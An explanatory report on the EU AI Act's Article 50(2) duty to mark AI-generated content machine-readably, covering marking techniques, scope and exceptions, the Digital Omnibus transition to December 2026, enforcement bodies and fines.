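# Machine-Readable Marking of AI-Generated Content under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

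## What does the EU AI Act require, and what is a machine-readable mark?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four risk categories. Article 50 sets the rules for one of these categories, systems that can mislead people about what they are seeing, reading or talking to. Article 50(2) requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise the material as artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market.

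### Marks for machines, labels for people

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four duties in Article 50. Two apply to providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market or put it into service under their own name. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, and they must mark the output of their generative systems. The other two apply to deployers, who use an AI system professionally under their own authority. Deployers must tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or categorising them by biometric traits, and they must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

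The marking duty is separate from the duty to disclose deepfakes. A mark is a signal for machines, in or attached to the content, while a label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as an "AI" icon. If an advertising agency uses an image generator to put a celebrity into a scene that never took place, the company that provides the generator has to mark the image, and the agency has to put a label where viewers will notice it. The agency cannot rely on the mark instead, because the European Commission expects viewers to perceive the disclosure without any technical tool. A company that builds its own generator and publishes deepfakes with it has to both mark and label them.

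The mark covers much more material than the label. In an example from the European Commission, an AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label because it does not inform the public on a matter of public interest. Article 50(2) has no such condition, so the provider of the system that produced the novel must still mark it. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, treats a deepfake that a private person makes at home and posts on social media as personal use outside the Act, so that person does not have to label it. The provider must still mark the deepfake, because its duty does not depend on who uses the system. The mark is then the only sign of AI origin that Article 50 requires, and viewers learn of that origin only if they or the platform check for the mark.

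### Act, Guidelines and Code

Three documents set out the marking duty, and they differ in legal force. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds providers directly in every member state. The Guidelines contain the Commission's interpretation of Article 50 and are not binding; only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Guidelines came out on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) had approved the content of a draft but postponed formal adoption until all the language versions were ready. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. Since an update on 5 November, it has offered them in English and 22 other languages.

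The third document is the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the Code) by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary for providers. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission calls adherence a "legally certain" way to do so, while Bontcheva and colleagues more cautiously state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Inspections will be simpler for signatories, since the authorities will concentrate on whether they have kept to the Code, but signing does not protect them if a court later reads the Act more strictly.

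The Code is voluntary, but it is likely to serve as a benchmark even for providers that don't sign it. Those providers must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the Code.

### Article 50(2), clause by clause

Article 50(2) has three sentences in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces. One creates the duty to mark AI-generated content, one sets the quality that technical solutions must reach, and one lists exceptions, chiefly for standard editing, insubstantial changes and authorised law enforcement.

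The duty falls on providers of AI systems, "including general-purpose AI systems", that generate synthetic audio, image, video or text content. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or photo app, and a model is the trained network underneath. A firm that builds an app on another company's model and sells it under its own name is therefore a provider and must mark the app's output. It may rely on a watermark built in by the model's developer, but the European Commission makes the firm responsible for demonstrating that the result complies. The duty applies wherever the provider is located if people use its system's output in the Union, though incidental or unforeseeable use there should not be enough to trigger it. Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content do not have to mark it, but the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks it already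 carries.

Outputs must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission takes "machine-readable" to mean that software can easily identify, recognise and extract the mark without human help. The letters "AI" in the corner of a picture may accompany such a mark but cannot replace it.

Because the content must also be "detectable", the provider must make available a means of finding the mark, with results that a person can read. A company that embeds an excellent watermark but offers nobody a detector, a tool that checks for that mark, does not comply with the Act.

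Article 50(5) requires the information under all four duties to reach people by their first exposure. Read literally, that seems to require a label, meaning a notice next to every AI-generated picture. The Commission avoids this by treating "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detector to verify an item. The wording of Article 50(5) does not obviously support that reading, although the literal one would leave little difference between a mark and a label.

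The second sentence requires technical solutions to have four qualities. The definitions below condense those in the Guidelines; the failures are illustrations.

| Quality | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and enables people to tell its AI output from other content | The detector returns a code that an ordinary reader cannot interpret |
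| Reliable | It identifies AI output accurately in normal conditions, across everything the system produces | The detector reports a mark in a holiday snapshot that no AI touched |
| Robust | It stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The mark disappears when someone crops the picture |
| Interoperable | It works across different providers, systems and techniques | A journalist has to try twenty companies' detectors one by one |

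*Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) objected that the Act defines none of these criteria operationally, so providers have no test to pass. The later Guidelines and final Code partly answer this objection by defining the criteria in words, but they set no thresholds for passing. Bontcheva and colleagues call for low error rates without giving a figure, and they attach no quantitative metric to effectiveness. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry practice, so providers largely choose their own tests. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, can review the results.

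The same sentence requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot cite its small engineering team as a reason that a technique is infeasible. No provider has to use a technique that is not yet on the market.

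The type of content matters most for free-form text, such as a chat reply, which consists of plain characters with no file to carry metadata. The Code therefore accepts a watermark alone for such text. Cost matters when a further technique would add little for its price. In the Commission's example, an AI system inside a car's navigation unit may use only metadata, provided that technical measures keep its output from leaving the unit. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which excludes research still at the experimental stage. It changes over time and providers have to keep up with it, so a solution that complies in 2026 may fall short a few years later.

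All these qualifiers appear in the sentence about quality, not in the one that creates the duty. On the wording alone, a provider could use a weaker mark where a stronger one is infeasible or too expensive, but could not leave the mark out. The Commission is more lenient in its Guidelines and lets a few kinds of output go unmarked on grounds of feasibility or proportionality, including some real-time content in video games. Providers who leave such output unmarked are relying on Guidelines that do not bind a court.

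The Act explains the purpose of the duty in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no obligations of their own. *Recital 133*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that people find synthetic content increasingly hard to tell from human work, and it names the dangers as misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. It then lists, without ranking them, techniques that providers might use singly or in combination: watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods for proving origin and authenticity, logging, fingerprints "or other techniques". Providers can apply the techniques in the finished system or in the underlying model, so the developer of a widely used model can do the work once for everyone who builds on it.

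A mark can contain little information. It concerns how the content came about and does not have to identify anyone, and the European Commission warns against processing information about the content's creator for marking purposes. The Commission also does not require providers to record a file's full history of origin and edits.

### One photograph, five techniques

Public debate often calls all these techniques "AI watermarking". Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the EU and found the terminology inconsistent. They reserve "watermarking" for methods that embed detectable patterns in the content. The Code's definition is narrower and covers only patterns that people cannot perceive and that survive alteration.

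To illustrate the differences, suppose someone uses an image generator to make a photorealistic image of a flooded railway station and saves the file. A friend takes a screenshot and posts it on a social network, where a newspaper's picture editor sees it and wants to know whether AI made the image.

With signed metadata, the generator writes a short record into the file, beside the image data, stating that AI produced the picture. It also adds a cryptographic signature made with a secret key. Anyone with the original file can read the record and check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has tampered with what the provider signed. The record can also include details such as the system's name and the time of creation. But the screenshot is a new file containing only what was on the screen, so the editor finds no record in it.

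A watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that the matching detector can recognise. A screenshot reproduces the pixels at least approximately, so the pattern can survive and the editor may be able to find it. The editor needs the right detector, because different watermarking techniques generally require different ones. Signed metadata holds a lot of detail but is easier to lose than a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that in most cases no single marking technique achieves all four qualities, and the Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for files that can carry both.

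In fingerprinting, the provider leaves the photograph unchanged, computes a condensed description of how it looks, and keeps that description in a database. When the editor submits the screenshot, the provider computes the same kind of description from it and searches for a close match. Small changes to a picture barely change its description, so the screenshot should still match. The method's weak point is its reliance on the database, because the editor has to ask the right provider and that provider must have kept the entry.

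With logging, the provider stores each output verbatim and later checks whether a submitted item matches one of them. This suits text, where a passage can match word for word. The screenshot of the station is a different file from the original, so an exact lookup would miss it. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that fingerprinting may be preferable for pictures and sound. Storing everything people generate is also a privacy problem, so the Code gives users control over what a provider logs and how long it keeps the logs.

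Fingerprinting and logging leave no trace in the photograph, so "marked" is a loose description of such a picture, but Recital 133 lists both techniques. The Code treats them as optional supplements and does not accept either alone as sufficient.

Forensic detection examines the screenshot for statistical traces that AI generation tends to leave. It is the only one of the five techniques that could identify the flooded station image as AI-generated if the generator's provider had never marked, fingerprinted or logged anything. But its result is inferred from the picture's appearance, whereas the other techniques look for something the provider placed or stored. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues judged forensic tools not yet mature enough to meet the requirements of Article 50(2). Signatories may offer one as an extra, and they may restrict its results to verified experts.

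## Which AI systems and outputs have to be marked?

Providers need these techniques only for output that falls under Article 50(2). The Act names four kinds of content and three exceptions but gives little detail. The detail is in the Guidelines, the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The Commission put an earlier version, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), out for consultation on 8 May 2026. Several boundaries of scope changed between that draft and the final text, which appeared in July.

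### What counts as synthetic content

The duty covers new content that an AI system generates, such as a song made from a written prompt, and existing content that it manipulates, such as a voice recording that it alters. It applies to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, and to specialised ones, such as a tool that only produces product photos.

The content also does not have to be entirely artificial. If a journalist pastes three paragraphs into a chatbot and gets them back with a fourth, the reply can count as synthetic content even though the journalist wrote most of it.

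The European Commission defines the four kinds of content by what people can perceive. Text, for example, is a sequence of characters or numbers that a person can read and understand. Video with sound needs marks on both the pictures and the sound. Virtual reality counts as video, and the duty also covers 3-D images. Providers only have to mark the finished item, not the point clouds and meshes (geometric data) that software uses to build it.

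AI must also have made or changed the content. A music playlist only arranges existing songs, and a smart meter only records consumption, so neither needs a mark. An internal system that extracts figures from invoices and puts them in a table doesn't need one either, unless it also writes a summary of them.

### Model makers and system providers

When one company trains a model and another builds an app on it, the marking duty falls on the app builder, but the research literature is inconsistent on this. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) says the Act requires providers to mark the outputs of their general-purpose models. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) argues that Article 50 places no duty on companies that only develop models, because a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The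 Guidelines support this narrower reading.

A company that builds an app on another company's model is legally responsible for marking the text it generates, but may be unable to do so. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the kind of text watermark Google and Anthropic use works while the model is choosing each word. An app builder that receives finished sentences has no access to that step. It could log the sentences itself, but the Code does not accept logging alone. In practice it needs the model's developer to add the watermark, which the European Commission encourages but does not require. For models that pose systemic risk, marking may also form part of the safety measures that Article 55 requires, but only "where appropriate".

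A company can also become a provider by changing somebody else's system. If it buys an image generator, trains it further on its own pictures and puts the result into service under its own name, it is the provider of a new system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. A company that connects a purchased system to its work processes without modifying it does not take on the marking duty. A public authority that develops a system for its own use has the marking duty even though it sells nothing.

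### Providers outside the EU and open-source systems

For a system sold only outside the EU, the marking duty depends on how people come to use its output in the Union. Suppose a Brazilian company offers an image generator only in Brazil. If a holidaymaker posts one of its pictures from Lisbon, that use is incidental and should not trigger the duty by itself. If the company sells the generator to agencies that produce advertisements for Portugal, use in the Union is easy to foresee and the duty probably applies. Even in the holidaymaker's case, the European Commission leaves market surveillance authorities the power to treat the output as non-compliant.

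The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its rules, but under Article 2(12) the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50. Pictures from an open-source image generator therefore have to be marked like any others. Under the final Guidelines, the duty does not apply to open-source components, including models, datasets and tools, as long as they are not AI systems themselves. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, without any watermark, but whoever packages them into an app takes on the duty.

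It is less clear whether Article 50(2) applies to a hobbyist who runs the downloaded weights at home with a few lines of code. The Act's exclusion for private use covers only deployers' duties, and a private individual can in principle be a provider. Yet it would be odd to expect a hobbyist to offer the public a detector for pictures made at home.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, or to their output. The exclusion ends when someone uses the system or its output for another purpose.

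### Where editing ends

Two of the three exceptions in Article 50(2) concern editing. One covers AI systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, and the other covers systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Without these exceptions, an AI spellchecker would have to mark any text it corrected, and marks would no longer help people tell AI work from human work.

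The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. A change that affects the content's "meaning, style or intent" is no longer standard editing. The Commission uses much the same criteria to decide whether an alteration is substantial, and it gives a single list of examples for both exceptions to the marking duty, so providers can largely treat them as one. The duty applies to each output separately, so a writing assistant that corrects commas and also drafts whole letters has to mark only the letters.

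Spelling and grammar corrections and light stylistic polishing are exempt, but summaries and full rewrites need a mark. It is less clear whether a letter needs one when a chatbot makes it friendlier without changing its substance. Under the Commission's general definition, a change of style is enough to end the exception, but the Commission's example of a rewrite that needs a mark involves changes to "style, structure and meaning". A provider could defend either answer, but marking the letter is safer. Some text may carry a watermark even where an exception applies. Anthropic acknowledges that human writing edited by its Claude models also carries the company's watermark, as Nemecek and colleagues report.

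The most important change between the draft and final Guidelines is in how they treat AI translations. The European Commission's draft listed them with summaries as output that needs a mark, while the final text lists them with grammar correction as exempt. The Act's exception is for systems that do not substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof", which would normally mean that both must stay largely intact. A good translation preserves the meaning, but the machine chooses every word. A court could therefore reasonably agree with the draft that translations need a mark.

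The exemption for translation is also limited to text. If a tool dubs a politician's speech into another language in the politician's own voice, the provider has to mark the recording, because it contains realistic synthetic speech in a specific person's voice. The one exemption for cloned voices covers people who have lost the ability to speak and use a synthetic version of their own voice to communicate. Their output needs no mark because the technology only transforms authentic human input. This exemption is easy to apply to a dedicated communication aid, but a company that sells voice cloning to the general public usually cannot tell which customers are using it this way.

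Minor cropping of a photograph is exempt, but removing a person or object requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning and substance. The exemption presumably covers only minor crops because a tight crop can also remove a person. Object removal is harder for providers because they have to decide in advance which results to mark, and the same operation can produce edits that need a mark and edits that don't. Deleting a litter bin from a wedding photo doesn't change its substance, but deleting a minister from a summit photo does. Marking everything the tool produces is simple and catches the summit photo, but it also puts an AI mark on the wedding photo, which doesn't need one.

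Some of the exempt edits are quite extensive. AI may extend the edges of a picture to fit a different screen shape, or add colour to a black-and-white film, although it has to invent the additional pixels or the colours. It may also delete the background, which is the most questionable item on the list because the background often shows where somebody was and what was happening. The Commission presents all these edits as minor alterations, so a provider should not rely on the list when deleting the background changes what viewers understand from a photograph.

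### Law enforcement

The third exception covers generative systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Marking could expose an undercover investigator who uses an AI-generated profile picture, because the suspect could check the picture with a public detector.

The authorisation can come from EU law or from national law that complies with it, and the law must provide safeguards for other people's rights. The law does not have to name a particular AI system, as long as it generally permits the activity the authority uses the system for. If a police force uses the same generator for undercover work and for its recruitment posters, the exception applies only to the undercover work. The exception removes only the transparency duty. The European Commission stresses that the rules on disclosing evidence and on its admissibility in court still apply,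 which matters if synthetic material is included in a case file.

### Outputs outside the duty

Besides these exceptions, the European Commission considers several kinds of output to be outside the scope of Article 50(2). It reasons that the marking duty is meant to reduce deception by helping people recognise AI content, so the duty does not target content that people cannot perceive or are not expected to interpret, verify or act upon.

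Short outputs are one such group. They include single words, image captions, button labels and alt text, the picture descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. The Commission sets no maximum length, but the Code uses a threshold of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) for text. The argument from purpose works well for button labels but less well for captions, because people do read captions, and a false one under a genuine photograph of a riot may mislead them more than a page of AI-written prose. A better, practical reason for the exclusion is that a detector needs a fairly long passage to recognise a statistical text watermark.

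Communication between machines is outside the duty if software processes it automatically and no person sees it. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, books a hotel room for a customer. Its intermediate reasoning, web requests and clicks need no mark. If it emails the hotel to ask for a late check-in, a receptionist may read the message, so the agent's provider has to mark it. If the hotel also uses an agent and nobody reads the email, no mark is necessary. The sending agent's provider can rarely know this in advance, so it is safer to mark all such emails. Messages such as "Thanks, confirmed" probably count as short outputs. Under Article 50(1), the agent must also disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting whenever it is likely to be dealing with a person.

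The Commission also excludes interim material in closed industrial and product development workflows, including the production of films, games and advertising. A film studio that runs its own AI system can generate storyboards and test shots without marks, but the final output needs a mark. A company that sells a video generator to the public cannot tell whether a clip is a test shot or a finished advertisement, so it will normally have to mark both.

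A related exemption covers some business and industrial applications even when their output is final. It has three conditions, and the provider must meet all of them:

- The output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or maintenance instructions.
- Only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it.
- Nobody intends to share it outside the company, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

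Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, examined the draft version of this exemption for Conventus Law and found it much narrower than its name suggests. The exemption does not apply if a company plans to send an AI-generated design to a customer, supplier or contractor. Belitz expects that most industrial uses involve an outside recipient and will therefore need marking.

### From the draft to the final text

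The table sets out the main changes in scope between the two versions of the Guidelines.

| Subject | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI translation of text | Needs a mark | Exempt |
| Blurring faces, deleting backgrounds, colouring black-and-white pictures | Needs a mark | Exempt as minor alterations |
| Source code | Outside the duty, but undefined | Outside the duty, with a broad definition |
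| Open-source models and other components | No specific rule | Outside the duty unless they are AI systems in themselves |
| Systems on sale only outside the EU | Within the duty if people use the output in the EU | Same rule, but incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use is not enough by itself |
| Banks and security companies that investigate crime | Can qualify for the law enforcement exception | No longer mentioned; the text refers to public authorities |
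| Live content in video games | Can be exempt if players know that AI made it and nobody records it | Can be exempt only if marking is also technically infeasible |

Most of the changes narrow the duty, but those in the last two rows widen it. The change on games may matter to studios that had planned around the draft. Belitz had read the draft as giving studios "material relief", but under the final text, players' knowing that they are looking at AI content does not by itself remove the duty.

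According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the final text of the Guidelines would apply only once it was formally adopted. The marking duty began on 2 August regardless. The Commission's download page gives no adoption date, but the delay probably made little practical difference because providers already had the approved text.

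### Is source code really exempt?

The European Commission defines source code as content written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language and meant for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. Comments in ordinary language count as source code if they are an integral part of it.

Coding assistants often write documentation too. Belitz, working from the draft, considered code comments exempt but treated other explanatory material as ordinary text. That would include a README file, which introduces a software project to its users, and any explanation the assistant gives separately. The final text confirms that comments are exempt, and its definition is consistent with the rest of Belitz's reading. If an assistant edits a program and then describes the changes separately, its provider can leave the code unmarked but should mark the description.

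The definition of source code includes markup languages, and HTML is one of them. Taken literally, an AI-written news article would therefore count as source code if the system delivered it as a web page. The Commission can hardly have intended this. Readers see the article and not the HTML tags, so it makes more sense to treat the tags as code and the words as text.

The exclusion of source code has a doubtful basis in Article 50(2). The Article covers "text" without qualification, and code is not among its exceptions. The Commission defines text as characters that humans can read and interpret, and programmers read and interpret code. It then excludes source code "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters", and so comes close to admitting that code is text.

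The case for excluding code rests on the purpose of the duty, since a sorting function does not impersonate anyone or spread false news. The law firm William Fry attributes the exclusion to the technical nature of code. The argument is reasonable but does not fit the Commission's own test very well, because people do verify code and act on it. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project may want to know whether AI wrote a stranger's contribution, and a teacher may want to know whether it wrote a student's programming homework.

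Watermarks are hard to detect in code because the model often has little choice about what comes next, but this difficulty is not a firmer basis for exempting code. As Article 50(2) is worded, feasibility limits how good a mark has to be, not whether one is required. A provider could also have its system write a standard comment at the top of each file. Anyone could delete that comment, but software could read it easily.

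Nemecek and colleagues describe the duty without this exclusion, as one to mark "the content their systems produce", and they test watermarks on code as well as prose. This description is close to the wording of the Act but broader than what the Commission expects. They also report that the most prominent objection to Anthropic's text watermark in August 2026 was that it would make generated code worse. The Guidelines do not require code to be watermarked, so the Act, as the Commission interprets it, was not the reason for watermarking it.

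Regulators probably won't act against providers that leave code unmarked for now. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the Guidelines as intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, and Belitz expects those authorities to follow them closely. The Court of Justice could still reject the exclusion. To uphold it, the Court would have to find that source code is not text under Article 50(2), or that the purpose of the duty justifies an exception that the Article does not contain.

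## When does the duty apply, and who enforces it?

The date on which marking became compulsory under Article 50(2) depends on when the system reached the EU market. The AI Act originally set one date for everyone, 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market four more months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

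### How older systems got four more months

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, in a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Its best-known part postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards for them were late. A smaller part would have given providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 six months to comply with the marking duty, moving their deadline to 2 February 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a summary written for the European Parliament's research service.

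The delay was meant to give providers time to adapt their practices "without disrupting the market", according to Recital 38 of the final law. The law firm CMS argued in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the extra time would leave the obligations intact and merely recognise that compliance has to be technically and institutionally feasible. The timing partly supports this argument. The final Code came out 53 days before 2 August and the Guidelines only 13 days before, so providers that waited to learn what the Commission expected had very little time to build it. But the Act had been in force since August 2024, and providers had known for two years that they would need some kind of mark.

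CCIA Europe, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, asked for another six months on top of the Commission's six, which would have moved the deadline to August 2027.

Opposition came mainly from data protection and consumer bodies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in January 2026. According to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026), they supported simpler administration as long as it did not weaken fundamental rights protections. They also invited lawmakers to consider keeping the existing timetable for certain duties. Pingen, on the legal site eucrim, reports that they gave transparency as their example. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the Omnibus's delays more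 generally.

The benefit to providers and the harm to the public from the delay in marking are hard to measure. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, because it regarded the amendments as technical. It estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, but the items Niestadt lists make up almost all of that sum and do not include marking. The delay was limited to older systems, but most generators in use in August 2026 were presumably already on the market, so it still covered most AI-generated content.

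The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later. On 7 May, Council and Parliament negotiators reached a provisional deal that moved the deadline from the proposed 2 February 2027 to 2 December 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relying on an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, described this as a cut from six months to three. The final law specifies four months, which is the actual time between 2 August and 2 December.

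Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Until then the August deadline still applied to every provider, so a company that postponed its work in May was relying on the deal taking effect in time.

### What the transition rule covers

The new rule, Article 111(4) of the AI Act, applies to providers of generative AI systems "that have been placed on the market before 2 August 2026" and gives them until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). A system placed on the market on or after 2 August has to comply from its first day.

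Under the AI Act, a system is "placed on the market" when somebody first makes it available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot can qualify. A launch outside the EU does not count, so a company that had sold a video generator in the United States since 2024 and first offered it in the EU in September 2026 would have no transition period.

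The timing also depends on when the system was launched, not the model beneath it. Suppose a start-up launched a writing app under its own name in October 2026, using a language model that another company had offered since 2025. The app would be a new system, so the start-up would have to mark its output immediately. It might need the model developer's help to watermark text, but the developer could still be using the transition period for its own, older chatbot.

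Article 111(4) mentions only systems placed on the market, which leaves out organisations that build an AI system solely for their own use. In the Act's terms, they put the system into service but do not place it on the market. The neighbouring rule for older high-risk systems mentions both events. Read literally, Article 111(4) gave no extra time to a city council that had used its own text generator since 2025, so the council had to mark its output from 2 August. The European Commission nevertheless describes the transition in its Guidelines as covering systems "placed on the market or put into service" before that date, and the law firm Ropes & Gray describes it in the same way. Their reading is sensible, since there is no obvious reason to treat the council more strictly than a software company, but it goes beyond the text.

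The Omnibus did not delay the other duties in Article 50. From 2 August, an older chatbot had to tell people that they were talking to an AI, even if its provider had until December to mark its output. Deployers had to label deepfakes from the same date. An advertising agency that used an older image generator in September could therefore have to visibly label a picture that lawfully carried no machine-readable mark. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* advised such customers to ask whether their suppliers were relying on the transition period, and providers to document their reasons for relying on it.

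The transition is also separate from the Code's date of 2 February 2027 for its interoperability measures. The Commission first proposed that same date as the deadline for marking.

### An old generator, a new generator and an updated chatbot

The provider of an image generator on sale in the EU since 2024 could leave pictures unmarked through the autumn of 2026, but has had to mark new ones since 2 December 2026. Older high-risk systems are treated more generously, because most of them stay outside the new rules until their design changes significantly.

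The duty applied to an image generator launched in September 2026 from its first picture. Competitors were still selling unmarked pictures for about three months, but the generator's provider could not use that as an excuse.

The deadline is difficult to determine for a chatbot that has been available since 2024 but whose provider replaced the underlying model in October 2026. The provider had until December to start marking the chatbot's text if it remained the same system, but had to mark it from October if the new model made it a new system.

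Article 111(4) does not address updates, whereas the rule for high-risk systems brings an older system under the new requirements if its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus explains how to apply that rule. A provider could argue that lawmakers knew how to write such a condition and chose not to include one for marking. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the arrangement for high-risk systems needed a condition to end it and could otherwise last indefinitely. The transition for marking ended by itself after four months, so lawmakers may have seen no need for one.

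The European Commission's example of a company that retrains another provider's generator suggests that replacing a system's model creates a new system, because the retrained generator counts as one. It would be odd if further training had that effect but a complete change of model did not. However, the example is meant to settle which company is responsible, and it does not deal with a provider that updates its own product.

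The Guidelines refer to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the *Blue Guide*, a product counts as new after important changes that are meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type and that significantly affect its compliance. Routine updates do not make a product new. A provider that swapped in a slightly better model and kept the chatbot's name and functions could reasonably argue that it was still the same system. That argument would be much weaker if the October release also let a text-only chatbot produce video.

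Neither the Act nor the Guidelines settle this question, so the safe course was to mark output from October. The same duty now applies to old and new systems, so the question matters only for what such chatbots produced before 2 December. It could still come up in an investigation, because the EU's AI Office has five years to act on an infringement by a provider it supervises.

### Content from before the duty

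Providers do not have to mark content their systems produced before 2 August 2026. For marking, the European Commission looks at when the system generated or altered the content, not when it was published, so a picture made in July 2026 and first posted in October needs no mark. Under the separate rule for labelling public-interest text, however, an article that a deployer generated in July and published in October without human review does need a label.

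The provider of an older generator almost certainly does not have to mark pictures that the generator produced during the transition. It had no duty to mark them at the time, and nothing in Article 111(4) requires it to mark them afterwards. The Commission's statement on older content refers only to 2 August and does not mention these pictures.

A later edit can trigger the marking duty. If somebody uploads the July picture to an AI editor in 2027 and adds a crowd to it, the editor's provider has to mark the result as new, manipulated output, though the original file remains unmarked.

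The Commission encourages deployers and others who hold older deepfakes to label them voluntarily, but it does not expect disproportionate efforts, such as auditing a whole picture archive or changing packaging that has already been printed. A large stock of unmarked AI content will therefore remain in circulation, however strictly Article 50(2) is enforced.

### Who checks compliance

Three kinds of authority enforce the marking duty, and the European Commission describes the national market surveillance authorities as the main ones. Each member state designates its own. Market surveillance authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. For example, a newspaper that finds no marks in a new generator's pictures could complain even if it had suffered no damage.

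The second enforcer is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the Omnibus it has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, where the same company or corporate group provides both the model and the system
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services

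National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group, including AI in products covered by EU safety legislation and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mark their output, because each runs on its provider's own general-purpose model. A small company that builds a photo app on somebody else's model answers to a national authority. The Commission calls the AI Office's role "limited", which is probably right by number of companies, since many firms build apps on models they did not develop, but less accurate by amount of AI-generated content.

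A single deepfake can involve both enforcers. If an agency makes one with a large provider's chatbot and publishes it without a label, the AI Office handles any missing mark. A national authority handles the missing label, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it declines.

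The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, and order a provider to give access to its AI system and explain how it works. These powers matter for marking because outsiders can usually test a watermark only through the detector the provider offers. Before the Office finds a violation, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding instead of pursuing the case. If a provider ignores a decision, the Office can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

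The third enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, is responsible when an EU institution, body or agency provides or uses the system. For example, it would handle the case if an EU agency built its own text generator and left the output unmarked.

Ropes & Gray warns that the many national authorities involved may sometimes interpret the duty differently. One authority could accept a provider's argument that a particular watermark is infeasible while another rejects it. The firm recommends the Code as a partial remedy, since signatories can rely on it whichever authority supervises them.

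### Fines

A provider that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a business, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business but are not yet large.

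The difference can be considerable, as these invented companies show.

| Provider | Which limit applies | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €40 billion | The higher | €1.2 billion |
| Large company, turnover €300 million | The higher | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million | The lower | €3 million |
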